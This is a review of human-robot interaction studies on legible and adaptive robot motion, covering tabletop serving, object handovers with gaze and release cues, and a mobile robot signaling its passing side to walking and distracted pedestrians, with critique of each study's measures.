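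The researchers taught Baxter its movements by guiding the arm by hand. The predictable movements were direct, and the legible ones swung wide to stay clear of the other cups. The researchers also programmed a "hybrid" robot that chose between the two each time. It swung wide when the other cups were all on one side and the arm could approach from the free side. It moved directly when other cups closely surrounded the target, when cups stood on the side the arm would come from, or when only one cup was left. The researchers based these rules on their own trials, in which people had found the wide movements more confusing than the direct ones when the cups were less than 50 cm apart.

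Each group practiced with direct movements and then did one round with each kind of motion, in random order. A full movement took 8.5 seconds.

| Motion | Median time to realize "it is serving me" | Median time to realize "it is serving someone else" | Movements that confused people about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
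| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

People who were about to get water did not realize it any sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The hybrid robot was significantly faster than both. Faria and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the workspace and the presence of other people can cancel the advantage that legible motion had in the tea-order experiment.

Legible motion may have helped the people whom the robot was not serving. They realized about a second sooner that it was not serving them. The paper gives p = 0.77 for this comparison, but the reported test statistic, Z = −1.778, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.075, so 0.77 is probably a misprint for 0.077. Even that is above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers set because they were making several comparisons. The difference in error counts was in the same direction and was also not significant.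 A wide swing may clearly show people that the arm is moving away from them without showing the person on the other side, or in the middle, that it is coming their way.

The hybrid robot only chose between the same two kinds of movement, but it did better than either alone. This is possible if each kind suits different layouts, as the observer model implies. In that model, the direct path is the clearest one to the middle of three goals. The comparison isn't perfectly even. The robot picked cups at random, so some rounds may have been easier than others, and 11 groups can't be divided equally among the six possible orders of the three motions. The last person in each round also knew that their turn had come and reacted immediately, so a third of the response times for "it is serving me" involved no real inference.

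Participants rated the hybrid motion as easier to read than the other two, but their ratings of trust, safety and the robot's capability did not differ significantly between the three motions. When asked which motion was the least confusing, nine participants chose predictable, 13 chose legible and 11 chose hybrid, even though direct movements had caused six of the seven mix-ups.

According to Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues, Faria's group later developed a planner that searches for the best movement for all viewers together. The group tested it on people with simulated videos, so it remains unclear whether the planner would help three people actually sharing a robot. Faria and colleagues also point out that their participants had nothing to do but wait for water. People with work of their own would watch the arm less closely.

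### A robot that also reads the person's intent

*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which both partners had to make inferences, rather than only the person, as in the tea-order task. The participant picked up a cup from the left or right side of the table, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then moved to one of two bins to empty its cup, and the participant had to empty theirs into the same bin.

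The researchers had the robot move to the bin either directly or legibly. They also had it either track a blue glove on the participant's hand, which let it predict the choice of cup before the person grasped it, or wait until a cup had disappeared from the table. All 18 participants, university students, worked with each of the four combinations for four rounds.

Legible motion had only a marginal effect on how soon people started toward a bin (p < 0.09), and no significant effect on how long they then took to begin pouring. Having the robot read the person's intent did not significantly improve these times either. As in the tea-order experiment, the design hid any extra time that legible motion might need. The robot's movements took 60.5 seconds in the legible version and 62.0 seconds in the predictable one.

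People nevertheless liked the legible robot better. They rated the team as more fluent, and the robot as more capable and as contributing more. Fourteen of the 18 thought one of the four programs was clearly the best, and 11 of those 14 picked one with legible motion. Seven chose the combination of legible motion and intent reading.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with those from the tea orders, where legible motion cut coordination time substantially but was not rated significantly differently from predictable motion. The choice of conditions may explain the discrepancy. The tea-order participants also worked with an erratic functional robot, which probably made the other two seem much alike. Chang's participants did not, so they could use more of the scale for the smaller difference.

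Chang and colleagues noticed that many participants timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to finish quickly. A person who works out the bin early and then waits to pour with the robot saves no time, but may well feel the teamwork went better.

Chang and colleagues also measured the share of time that the person and the robot were both moving. It was lowest when the robot moved directly and did not read intent. It rose with either legible motion or intent reading, but having both did not raise it further. They suggest that people matched the pace of a robot that was consistently quick or consistently slow. They proposed this after seeing the data, and nobody has tested it in this task. Their conclusion that a robot with both abilities may improve team performance rests mostly on people's opinions, since measured performance barely changed.

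### Robots that adapt instead of signaling

A robot can also make shared work easier by staying out of the person's way. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that adapted its movements to the person beside it with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people completed the task 5.57% faster. Person and robot spent 19.9% more time moving at the same time and stayed 15.1% farther apart, while the robot was idle 17.3% less and the person 2.96% less. People also reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

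Legible motion did not clearly produce this kind of improvement in working time in the tea-order experiment. A likely reason is that people benefit from an arm that keeps clear of them even when they aren't looking at it. Legible motion helps only if they watch the arm, draw the right conclusion and are confident enough to act on it.

The figures can't show which approach is better because the tasks and the measures of completion time differed. Adapting to the person does not always help, as Chang's study of a robot that inferred people's intent showed. The two aims can also conflict, because a robot's detour around someone's hand may bend toward the wrong cup.

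People who share a table with a robot do not always benefit from knowing what it will do next. In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021), 84 people sorted colored blocks while a Baxter robot sorted blocks of other colors at the same table. Just before it moved, the robot could signal which arm it would use, for example by turning its head or twitching an elbow. People who saw a motion signal were more likely to notice that the robot was announcing its movements (4.9 out of 7, against 2.9 without a signal), but they did not report understanding the robot significantly better. They could do most of their own sorting without knowing which block the robot would pick up next, whereas the tea-order participants could do nothing until they knew which cup to use.

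### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 nobody seems to have repeated the tea-order comparison with a person and a robot arm sharing a task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still cites the 2015 experiment as its evidence that the way a robot moves affects collaboration even when the movement achieves its immediate goal. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) treats as an assumption that one partner's legible movement helps the other perform, and sets out to examine this for handovers.

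Recent evidence is stronger for robots that infer people's intent. In *GEAR*, Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025) had 30 people assemble objects with an arm that fetched parts based on where the person looked. Participants reported less physical demand and effort than when they used a touchscreen, especially in the more complex assembly. Inferring intent seems to have helped more here than in Chang's study, probably because it replaced a separate action. Chang's participants had to pick up the cup anyway, so the glove only let the robot start a little earlier. The *GEAR* study did not compare legible with direct movements of the arm.

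Unlike the earlier experiments, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025) placed a second demand on people's attention. Participants predicted which target an industrial arm would move to and also had to do a timed memory task, which is closer to a real job than waiting for a cup of water. However, the cues were eyes or arrows on the robot's display, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bent path would help a busy person.

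*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) found that legible choices made teams more efficient at collaborative tasks, but the teammates were artificial agents. An agent that acts as soon as it makes an inference can use earlier information to work faster. The people who worked with HERB instead looked back to make sure, and Chang's participants waited so that they could pour together with the robot.

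## Experiments on robots handing objects to people

People who worked with HERB on the tea orders could look at the arm again before acting on a guess. People have less chance to do that during a handover, because the robot can't let go of the object until someone is holding it. A person who reaches late makes the robot wait, and one who reaches early ends up tugging at the object while the robot is still gripping it.

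### What the receiver has to work out

In *Object Handovers*, Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) divide a handover into a pre-handover phase, which lasts until the receiver touches the object, and a physical exchange, which lasts from then until the giver lets go. Before the exchange, the receiver has to learn that the robot is offering the object, where to meet its hand and when to take hold. The receiver can infer some of this from context. In *Towards Seamless Human-Robot Handovers*, Strabala et al. (2013) give the example of a man handing out flyers, who holds them close when nobody is near and reaches out when someone approaches.

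A robot shows that it is offering an object by stretching out its arm with the object's free side toward the receiver. The direction of the arm shows where the exchange will happen, and so can the robot's gaze (for most robots, the direction of the head). The receiver can judge when to take hold by the arm stopping, the robot looking up at their face, or its grip loosening. Speech could convey all of this, but Ortenzi and colleagues note that it can make coordination worse when people must divide their attention between seeing and hearing.

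The receiver usually already knows what the object is and who it is for. The observer model, which picks one goal out of several, is therefore of little use for handovers, and few handover experiments test an exaggerated path. Some experiments study the arm's poses or path, and others add gaze, a delayed release or augmented-reality overlays as cues.

### Poses that invite people to take the object

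In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues first studied a public demonstration in which the robot HERB served drinks. HERB picked up a bottle, turned toward a visitor, said "Please take the drink" and waited for the visitor to pull on the bottle. If the visitor didn't pull within 10 seconds, HERB dropped the bottle into a bin.

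Visitors took the drink in 29 handovers. In 15 of these they grabbed for it too early, in 7 the demonstrator had to prompt them, and only 7 went smoothly. Another 28 drinks ended up in the bin. The robot, HERB, held the bottle in its final position while still turning, so visitors couldn't tell from the arm when to take it.

The researchers then asked 50 people to sort pictures of HERB holding a drink into categories such as carrying, showing and handing over. The arm was extended in all four poses that people mostly sorted as handing over. The hand's position on the object mattered less, and the object's tilt mattered least.

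In the main experiment, 24 people sat at a computer while HERB drove up with a bottle. It held out the bottle either in a typical handover pose, with the arm extended, or in a more neutral one. On the way, it carried the bottle either close to its body or almost in the final pose, only 10 cm further back. Half the participants watched HERB approach. The others had to press the space bar for every letter on the screen except X.

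| Pose while carrying | Pose while handing over | People who tried to take the bottle too early |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the body | Arm extended | 0 of 24 |
| Close to the body | Neutral | 0 of 24 |
| Almost the final pose | Arm extended | 9 of 24 |
| Almost the final pose | Neutral | 3 of 24 |

When HERB carried the bottle close to its body, people held it for significantly less time before HERB let go (p < 0.01). The extended arm most clearly means "take this", but it caused the most trouble when HERB drove up with it already extended. Six people took hold of the bottle while the robot was still moving. Three of those doing the letter task reached for it, gave up, went back to the screen and tried again later.

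The change of pose did not significantly shorten the time HERB waited, after its arm stopped, for the person to take the bottle. The benefit was that people's hands were free for longer. Participants doing the letter task missed an average of 2.54 letters when HERB carried the bottle close to its body and 3.05 when it did not, although the paper reports no significance test for this difference.

The extended arm by itself made no significant difference to either wait. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had told everyone to take the bottle, and HERB did nothing else with it. A clear pose would probably matter more to someone who wasn't expecting a handover, like the visitors who were busy talking when HERB offered them a drink.

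### Where the robot looks

In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing* (2014), Moon, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a robot's gaze affects when people reach for an object it is handing them. They first filmed 12 people handing bottles to one another. In 68% of the 120 handovers, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands and kept looking there. In another 13%, the giver looked there but also looked up at the receiver near the end.

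The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a humanoid robot on wheels, and had it hand water bottles to 102 people at a university orientation event. In a third condition, the robot kept its head pointed at the ground while its arm reached out. The arm made the same 2.02-second movement every time. Infrared sensors recorded when each person's hand crossed the edge of the table. The results from 96 people were usable.

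| Where the robot looked during the handover | Average time at which people reached |
|---|---|
| Down at the ground | 2.54 s |
| At the handover point, then up at the person's face | 2.26 s |
| At the handover point | 1.91 s |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is significant (p < 0.005), and it is large, at nearly one standard deviation. People typically reached for the object half a second after the arm stopped if the robot looked at the ground, and slightly before if it looked at the handover point.

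These figures come from each person's first handover with the robot. On the second, people reached earlier overall, so some of the advantage may disappear with practice. The baseline also matters, because a robot that looks at the ground while offering a bottle may seem inattentive. A head that faced forward might have delayed people less.

People reached earliest when the robot kept looking at the handover point, but they tended to prefer the robot that looked up at them. Of the 32 people who experienced both, 21 preferred the one that looked up, and some wrote that the eye contact confirmed that they could take the bottle. But preferences across the three conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and people tended to prefer whichever handover came second. Twelve people said they had noticed no difference.

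Moon and colleagues had expected people to reach sooner when the robot looked up at their faces, and suspected that people had instead paused to meet its gaze. In *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, Zheng, Moon and colleagues (2014) examined videos of 97 participants frame by frame. They confirmed that the robot's gaze affects when people reach, and found that it also affects where people look. They say this effect on where people look explains some of the unexpected results.

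In work published in 2015, the group also had the robot look at the receiver's face throughout the handover. People reached even earlier than when it kept looking at the handover point. Shifting its gaze between the two did not make people reach sooner, but they felt this communicated the timing better than a steady gaze did. They also found the robot more likeable when it looked at their face.

This complicates Moon and colleagues' explanation that gaze shows people where the exchange will happen. Gaze can do that. In *I reach faster when I see you look*, an experiment on a shared block task, people took 233 milliseconds longer to locate and touch the right block when sunglasses hid their partner's eyes. A humanoid robot's gaze also helped people respond faster. But those people had to find one block among nine, whereas the PR2 always offered a single bottle in the same place. A robot that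 looks at someone's face doesn't show them where the bottle will be, so people may have reached early because they felt the robot was ready for them.

Gaze seems to matter less when people hand objects to a robot. In two 2020 experiments, people who watched videos of these handovers clearly preferred a robot that looked from the giver's face to the giver's hand. The differences were weaker when people did the handovers themselves, and there was no evidence that the robot's gaze affected when they started.

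### Holding on for a second longer

People receiving an object mostly watch the robot's hand, so they can easily miss its head movements. Also in 2014, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues tried to draw attention to the head by having HERB hold on to the object for longer (*Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*). HERB handed colored blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into a yellow box and a blue box. As each person took hold of a block, HERB turned its head toward one of the boxes to suggest where to put it. For half the participants, HERB let go as its head began to turn, and for the others it let go a second later, once its head had finished turning.

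The researchers made the suggestions odd on purpose. The last block was 70% one color, but HERB looked at the box of the other color. With the delay, 63% of people followed this suggestion, compared with 19% without it (p < 0.01). The delay also raised the share who realized that HERB was making suggestions from 38% to 75%, and people spent about twice as long looking at its head.

For a block that was half yellow and half blue, the paper reports that 75% of people followed the suggestion with the delay and 56% without it. The second figure should probably be 44%, which better fits both the overall rate of 59% and the test statistic. The 56% would then be the share who did not follow the suggestion. The difference falls just short of significance either way (p = 0.057).

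Noticing the suggestion does not fully explain the effect. Among people who noticed the odd suggestion, 83% followed it when there was a delay and 33% when there was not, although this comparison includes only 18 people. They may have taken the delay as a sign that HERB meant the suggestion.

Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that the delay made the handover less smooth. They cite about half a second for a transfer between two people, so an extra second is long by comparison. A few participants responded by concentrating harder on pulling the block free. The delay did not help people work out when to take hold, and it is useful only when the robot has something else to communicate, in this case where the object should go next.

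### The path and speed of the arm

In *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested the shape of the arm's path directly. A table-mounted robot arm handed three objects to each of 32 people along four paths, one straight and three curved, all of which came from models of how people reach.

The path did not significantly affect anything the researchers measured. People began to reach after 4.15 to 4.28 seconds on average, and the robot began to release the object after 5.84 to 5.95 seconds. Ratings of fluency, trust, safety and predictability were also nearly the same for every path, and many participants said they could not tell the paths apart.

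This is weak evidence against legible motion, because the participants had almost nothing to infer. The handover point varied by no more than 3 cm in any direction, and everyone had practiced first. The arm also took four seconds to get there, while a handover between people takes about 1.2 seconds. On average, participants started reaching only after the arm had stopped, when the shape of its path could no longer help them. Calvert and colleagues also didn't test a clumsy or misleading path, so the result shows only that four reasonable paths worked equally well at low speed.

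The speed of the arm along its path seems to matter. For *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Róisín Keenan and Joost Dessing had people take a small peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. Participants held a metal stick with a virtual magnetic tip, which they had to bring within 7 mm of the top of the peg. In one experiment, 24 people received pegs from an arm that moved at a constant speed, accelerated steadily, or sped up and slowed down in other ways. They did better when the arm moved smoothly, and most of the benefit seemed to come from how it slowed down at the end rather than from a general resemblance to human motion. Keenan and Dessing also cite a 2010 study by Glasauer and colleagues, in which people reacted sooner to a smooth, human-like movement than to a conventional robotic one.

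In another experiment, the same 24 people had to match the angle of the peg. The researchers varied how early in the arm's movement this angle became visible, and people performed better when they could see it earlier. This comes closest to a test of legible arm motion in a handover, since people could tell in advance from the movement what they would have to do. Unlike in a real handover, the arm was virtual and couldn't hit anyone, and people used a stick instead of taking an object by hand. Keenan and Dessing chose this setup to isolate the effects of the movement, not to imitate a complete handover.

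### Overlays, and robots that receive objects

A person handing an object to a robot also has to know where and when the robot will take it. Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, displayed this information in a headset. The headset showed the outline of a cube at the robot's estimate of the real cube's position, and a transparent gripper where the robot planned to grasp it. Sixteen people handed over a cube with and without this overlay, wearing the headset both times. In half of the conditions, the researchers added an error of about 10 cm to the robot's estimate, so people had to move the cube into the gripper.

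When the robot was accurate, it failed to grasp the cube four times both with and without the overlay. When it misjudged the position, it failed four times with the overlay and ten times without, against 48 successful handovers in each case. People who could see the planned grasp moved the cube there quickly and then held still, while those who couldn't kept adjusting as the arm approached. The overlay therefore seems to help most when the robot is wrong, because it lets people see the mistake in time to compensate.

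On a scale of 1 to 5, the overlay raised the average rating of trust from 3.06 to 3.94, of safety from 3.78 to 4.31 and of how well people understood the robot's goals from 3.59 to 4.50. All three differences are significant. The rise in fluency from 3.16 to 3.56 is not significant (p = 0.105), although the paper's conclusion lists fluency among the improvements. The researchers did not measure how soon people moved.

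*A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) also describes people handing an object to a robot with the help of a headset. The 16 participants moved the object after the robot had started to approach, and the researchers recorded success rates, completion times and questionnaire answers.

A robot can also respond too early. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), Leusmann, Felder and colleagues had 20 people hand bottles to a robot arm after a starting chime. They tested five timings, with the arm starting to move between 2.4 and 6.0 seconds after the chime, on average. Participants rated each timing on a scale from too early to too late. A line fitted to their ratings crosses "right time" at 3.38 seconds, but timing explains only 28% of the variation. Ratings of fluency did not differ significantly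 between the five timings.

The 3.38 seconds is a stated preference for this particular setup. It includes the time people took to pick up the bottle, and the arm then needed another 4.62 seconds to arrive. Leusmann and colleagues contrast this preference with an earlier finding that people receiving an object from a robot prefer a reaction time of 429 to 626 milliseconds. They suggest that the setup, the robot's speed or people feeling safer when giving could explain the difference.

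### Whether an earlier reach makes a better handover

Suppose a robot can release a bottle 2 seconds after it starts to move, and a person's hand needs half a second to reach the bottle. The ideal time for the person to start reaching is then 1.5 seconds after the robot starts. If they start at 2.5 seconds, the robot waits for one second. If they start at 1 second, they have to hold the bottle for half a second before the robot lets go.

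An earlier reach is therefore an improvement only if the person would otherwise have been late, as people were when the PR2's head pointed at the ground. But Calvert and colleagues point out that gaze in that experiment affected when people reached, not when the robot released the bottle, so there is no evidence that people got their water sooner. Moon and colleagues warn that someone who grabs an object before the robot is ready may pull hard on it and damage or drop it. Cakmak and colleagues measured how long both partners waited, which is a better guide to the quality of a handover than reach time alone.

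Some recent robots adjust to the receiver, so the person has less to work out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people so that it could follow a moving receiver. Handovers were significantly faster than with a robot that assumed the receiver would stand still, and people found them more comfortable. As with Lasota and Shah's adaptive robot, the improvement came from the robot adjusting to the person.

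Other studies look at what happens after the exchange. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), 12 people received objects such as a hammer or a mug and had to use them immediately. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the angle at which the robot presents an object, with 60 handovers for each, and examined how well that angle suited the person's grasp. The angle matters because a receiver who has to turn a hammer around before using it can easily lose the half-second gained by reaching early. *Intent-Handover* (2025) concerns a similar choice, which part of the object the robot should grip, but its hypotheses are about people's trust in the robot and how safe and comfortable they feel.

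Someone who is busy may not want to reach for an object. *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025) describes a study in which 15 people played a typing game while a robot either handed them a plush toy or put it on the table. The researchers recorded typing performance and which method people preferred. Ortenzi and colleagues note that placing an object on a table gives the receiver more freedom over when and how to pick it up, while handing it over directly can save them some movement.

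## Experiments in which people walk past a mobile robot

When a person and a robot pass in a hallway, they have to stay out of each other's way, rather than bring their hands together as in a handover. Each needs to choose a side before they get too close. People coordinate this with glances, the angle of the body and small early sidesteps. Even so, two people sometimes step the same way, correct themselves, and step the same way again. A robot without lights or projected arrows has to rely mostly on its path and speed to prevent this.

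### Why the passing side matters more than the destination

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know whether it will pass on their left or their right so they can decide where to take their next few steps. They can usually tell which way it is heading, because the hallway has only two ends, and knowing its final destination wouldn't help them decide.

*Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) describes a planner for robots that move among pedestrians. The paper argues that a robot should communicate how it intends to avoid a collision rather than its final position, because the final position doesn't reflect how the people and the robot affect one another along the way.

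With a small change, the observer model can also describe a robot passing a person in a hallway. The candidate goals become "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" instead of two cups or two rooms. If the goals were the two ends of the hallway, the robot's direction of travel would leave little doubt about its goal. The most efficient path, straight down the middle, would then also be the most legible, but it wouldn't show which side the robot will pass on.

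The 2018 planner measures the passing side with angular momentum. For two walkers approaching head-on, this is roughly the sideways gap between their lines of travel multiplied by their closing speed. It is zero if they are on course to collide. Otherwise, its sign depends on the side on which they will pass, and its size grows with the gap. The planner estimates which sides nearby people are choosing and picks a movement that reinforces those choices. In simulations, this produced less entangled paths than common collision-avoidance methods, and a user study suggested that observers find less entangled paths easier to interpret.

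### Five strategies in one hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared the two kinds of signal in two experiments with people who were walking, published in 2026 as *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. They built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long out of room dividers and put an easel at each end. The 45 participants in the first experiment, mostly students in their early twenties, played factory inspectors. They walked back and forth, putting a colored sticker on each easel, while a Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot, drove the opposite way, supposedly to record the colors. They set off at the sound of a gong, so that they met the robot head-on each time.

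Each participant did five rounds of about 80 seconds, with six stickers per round and a different strategy each time. The researchers balanced the order of the strategies across participants. All five strategies used the same planner, which repeatedly looked three seconds ahead and chose the best movement. They differed in what the planner rewarded:

- With no legibility term, the robot only made progress and avoided collisions.
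- The destination strategy rewarded movement that made it clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side strategy steered toward a point to the left or right of the end of the hallway. The researchers assigned the side at random before the round, and the robot kept to it during each encounter.
- The adaptive-side strategy used the same points, but the robot kept choosing the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
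- Social Momentum, the 2018 method, rewarded angular momentum and so reinforced whichever passing side was emerging.

The table gives the estimated averages for the main measures.

| Strategy | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
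| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People also walked more smoothly when the robot signaled which side it would pass on. Their average acceleration, which rises when they change speed more, was significantly lower with each of the three passing-side strategies than with no legibility term. Acceleration was highest with the destination strategy. Unnecessary turning in their paths did not differ significantly, so unclear robot motion seems to have made people change speed more than it made them weave.

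The destination strategy probably did badly because it led the robot to drive straight at people. Participants complained that it ignored where they were and took the path they were already on. The experiment is a fair test of applying the tabletop definition of legibility in a hallway, but it can't show that knowing a robot's destination is useless, because everyone already knew the destination. In a lobby with several exits, pedestrians might be able to tell which side the robot will pass on from the exit it is heading for.

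### How early the conflict was resolved

To find conflict-resolution time, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. For example, if they are 3 m apart and their lines of travel are 20 cm apart, their centers will pass within 20 cm of each other unless one changes course, so they will collide. The conflict counts as resolved once one of them has veered enough for the predicted distance to rise above 80 cm and stay there. Conflict-resolution time is the time from that moment until the two are closest, so a longer time is better. The ranking of the strategies stayed the same for thresholds between 60 cm and 1 m.

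Participants walked at about 1.1 m/s and the robot drove at up to 0.33 m/s, so they approached each other at roughly 1.4 m/s. At that speed, 1.63 seconds corresponds to about 2.3 m between them, enough for a couple of relaxed steps. The 0.28 seconds with no legibility term corresponds to about 40 cm, and the 0.08 seconds with the destination strategy to about 12 cm. In those two conditions, the person and the robot were typically almost side by side before a comfortable pass was assured.

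Social Momentum resolved conflicts significantly earlier than the other two passing-side strategies. All three resolved them significantly earlier than the strategy with no legibility term and the strategy that signaled the destination, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that people understood earlier which side the robot would take. This is probably part of the explanation, but the measure would also improve if the person understood nothing. The predicted distance increases when the robot moves well aside, even if the pedestrian walks straight on, and Social Momentum made the widest and earliest sideways movements of the five.

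The robot's share of the avoidance estimates how much of the reduction in conflict came from the robot's own changes of speed and direction rather than the person's. Even with Social Momentum, that share was only 23%, so people still did more than three quarters of the avoiding, and they did it sooner with the passing-side strategies. But the robot also gave way more with the strategies that resolved conflicts early, and the experiment did not vary one of these factors while holding the other constant.

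The researchers added both measures after seeing that a questionnaire item on legibility showed no effect. A chance result is unlikely, because the differences are large and the second experiment reproduced the ranking for the three strategies it included. An experiment that specified conflict-resolution time as a measure in advance would still be stronger evidence.

### Ratings and the question that showed no difference

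Participants rated the two adaptive strategies, Social Momentum and adaptive-side, as significantly more competent than the other three. The fixed-side strategy got the same competence rating as the robot with no legibility term, although people walked more smoothly around it. Some participants said that the fixed-side robot didn't adapt to the way they walked or that it seemed aimless. Discomfort was low throughout. Participants reported significantly less discomfort with the adaptive-side strategy than with the fixed-side and destination strategies, but neither adaptive strategy was significantly more comfortable than no legibility term.

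Workload ratings followed a similar pattern. People found the destination strategy more mentally and physically demanding, and more frustrating, than either adaptive strategy. They also found the robot with no legibility term more mentally demanding and frustrating than the one using the adaptive side strategy. Ratings of effort, time pressure and the participants' own performance did not differ significantly. Participants thought the robot with no legibility term was more likely to bump into them than the one using Social Momentum. Researchers had earlier linked legible motion to feelings of safety in a virtual path-crossing task.

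Ratings of legibility itself did not differ significantly between the five strategies. Participants rated whether they could tell, quickly and accurately, "where the robot wants to go". This item comes from Dragan's work on reaching robot arms and is the closest the questionnaire comes to asking people to guess a goal.

The item's wording is a simpler explanation for this than the strategies being more considerate but no more legible. "Where the robot wants to go" most naturally means the end of the hallway, which was obvious under every strategy, so the item may have missed whether people could tell which side the robot would pass on. A question such as "I could tell early which side the robot would pass me on" would have been a better test, and stopping the robot midway and asking people to name the side would have been better still. The evidence that people inferred the side comes from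 how they walked, and Goyal and colleagues themselves call for studies that measure the inference directly.

### Signaling a side or choosing the polite one

Pedestrians in many places habitually pass each other on one side. In this hallway, people passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, far more than chance would produce. A robot might therefore do well by following the local habit without signaling.

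The fixed-side strategy lets the researchers check this because it picked sides at random, and so went against the habit in about half of its encounters. People still resolved conflicts much earlier with it than with the destination strategy or no legibility term. Encounters in those two conditions followed the habit more often (81% with the destination strategy and 76% with no legibility term), because the robot signaled no side and left the choice to the person. Following the habit therefore can't explain the differences in coordination.

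People walked more smoothly around the fixed-side robot, which signaled clearly but did not adapt to anyone's preferred side. The two adaptive strategies signaled clearly and let people have their preferred side, and only these strategies earned higher competence ratings. Their effect on acceleration did not differ significantly from that of the fixed side. An early commitment to either side therefore seems to be enough for smoother walking, while higher competence ratings seem to depend on letting people have the side they prefer.

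This reading is limited because, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the adaptive strategies combine signaling and accommodation by design, so the two can't be separated. Even the fixed-side robot left the middle of the hallway early, which gives a person more room whether or not they interpret it as a signal. A cleaner experiment would include a robot that frees up as much space but does so late, or one that signals a side early but barely moves over. The researchers also tuned each strategy separately, so small differences between the passing-side strategies could come from the tuning.

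### Pedestrians with something else on their minds

Participants in the first experiment did little besides walk and place stickers, whereas pedestrians in stations and offices look at phones, talk and carry things. The observer model can represent this distraction as a lower sensitivity to wasted distance. In the earlier example of two cups, bending the path raised the observer's certainty at the halfway point from 71% to 82%. If a distracted observer has a quarter of the original sensitivity, the same bend raises it only from 55% to 60%. The model therefore predicts that a given signal is much less useful to people who aren't paying attention. Goyal and colleagues instead expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, because distracted people need it more.

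In the second experiment, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering multiple-choice questions about it on a phone. Each person encountered the robot under three strategies: Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no legibility term. The researchers compared the results with those for the same strategies in the first experiment, so the distracted and attentive participants were different people.

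The distraction raised average mental demand to 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the attentive group, and slowed walking from 1.11 to 0.96 m/s. But it was fairly mild, since 91% of the participants answered every question correctly.

| Strategy | Conflict-resolution time, attentive | Conflict-resolution time, distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
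| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

The behavioral benefits remained in the distracted group. All three conflict-resolution times differed significantly from one another, and conflicts were resolved about a second and a half faster with Social Momentum than with no legibility term, much as before. People also accelerated less around the robot using Social Momentum than around the one with no legibility term (p < 0.05). The difference with the adaptive side was in the same direction but not significant.

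When participants were distracted, their ratings no longer differed between the strategies on any question. Their answers were more uniform, as if they had found the robot fine each time and thought little more about it. The way they walked suggests that legible motion still makes a difference to busy people, but a designer who relied only on the questionnaires would conclude that it doesn't.

The researchers found no evidence that distraction strengthened or weakened the effect of any strategy, so the results did not support the hypothesis that legible motion would help distracted people more. This is also unexpected under the observer model, though 45 people per group may be too few to detect a moderate change.

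Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to the robot's movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what it means. But part of the benefit may require no attention from the person, because the robot gets out of the way. Lasota and Shah's adaptive arm may have helped people at a workbench for the same reason. Around distracted people, the mobile robot did more of the avoiding (20%, compared with 14% without a legibility term) and changed speed more sharply. This might also explain why, oddly, conflicts ended earlier in the distracted group. Slower walking explains only a small part of that difference.

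### A robot slower than the people around it

In both experiments the robot's top speed was 0.33 m/s, the manufacturer's recommended limit and less than a third of the attentive participants' walking speed. The researchers therefore had to give the robot a shorter distance to cover so that it and the participant would finish at about the same time.

A slow robot is easy to avoid even at the last moment, and a collision with it isn't very frightening. Goyal and colleagues think this let participants in the second experiment concentrate on the listening task. Signals from a faster robot could be either more or less useful. People would have less time to use them, but an early signal would help more because people might not be able to swerve at the last moment.

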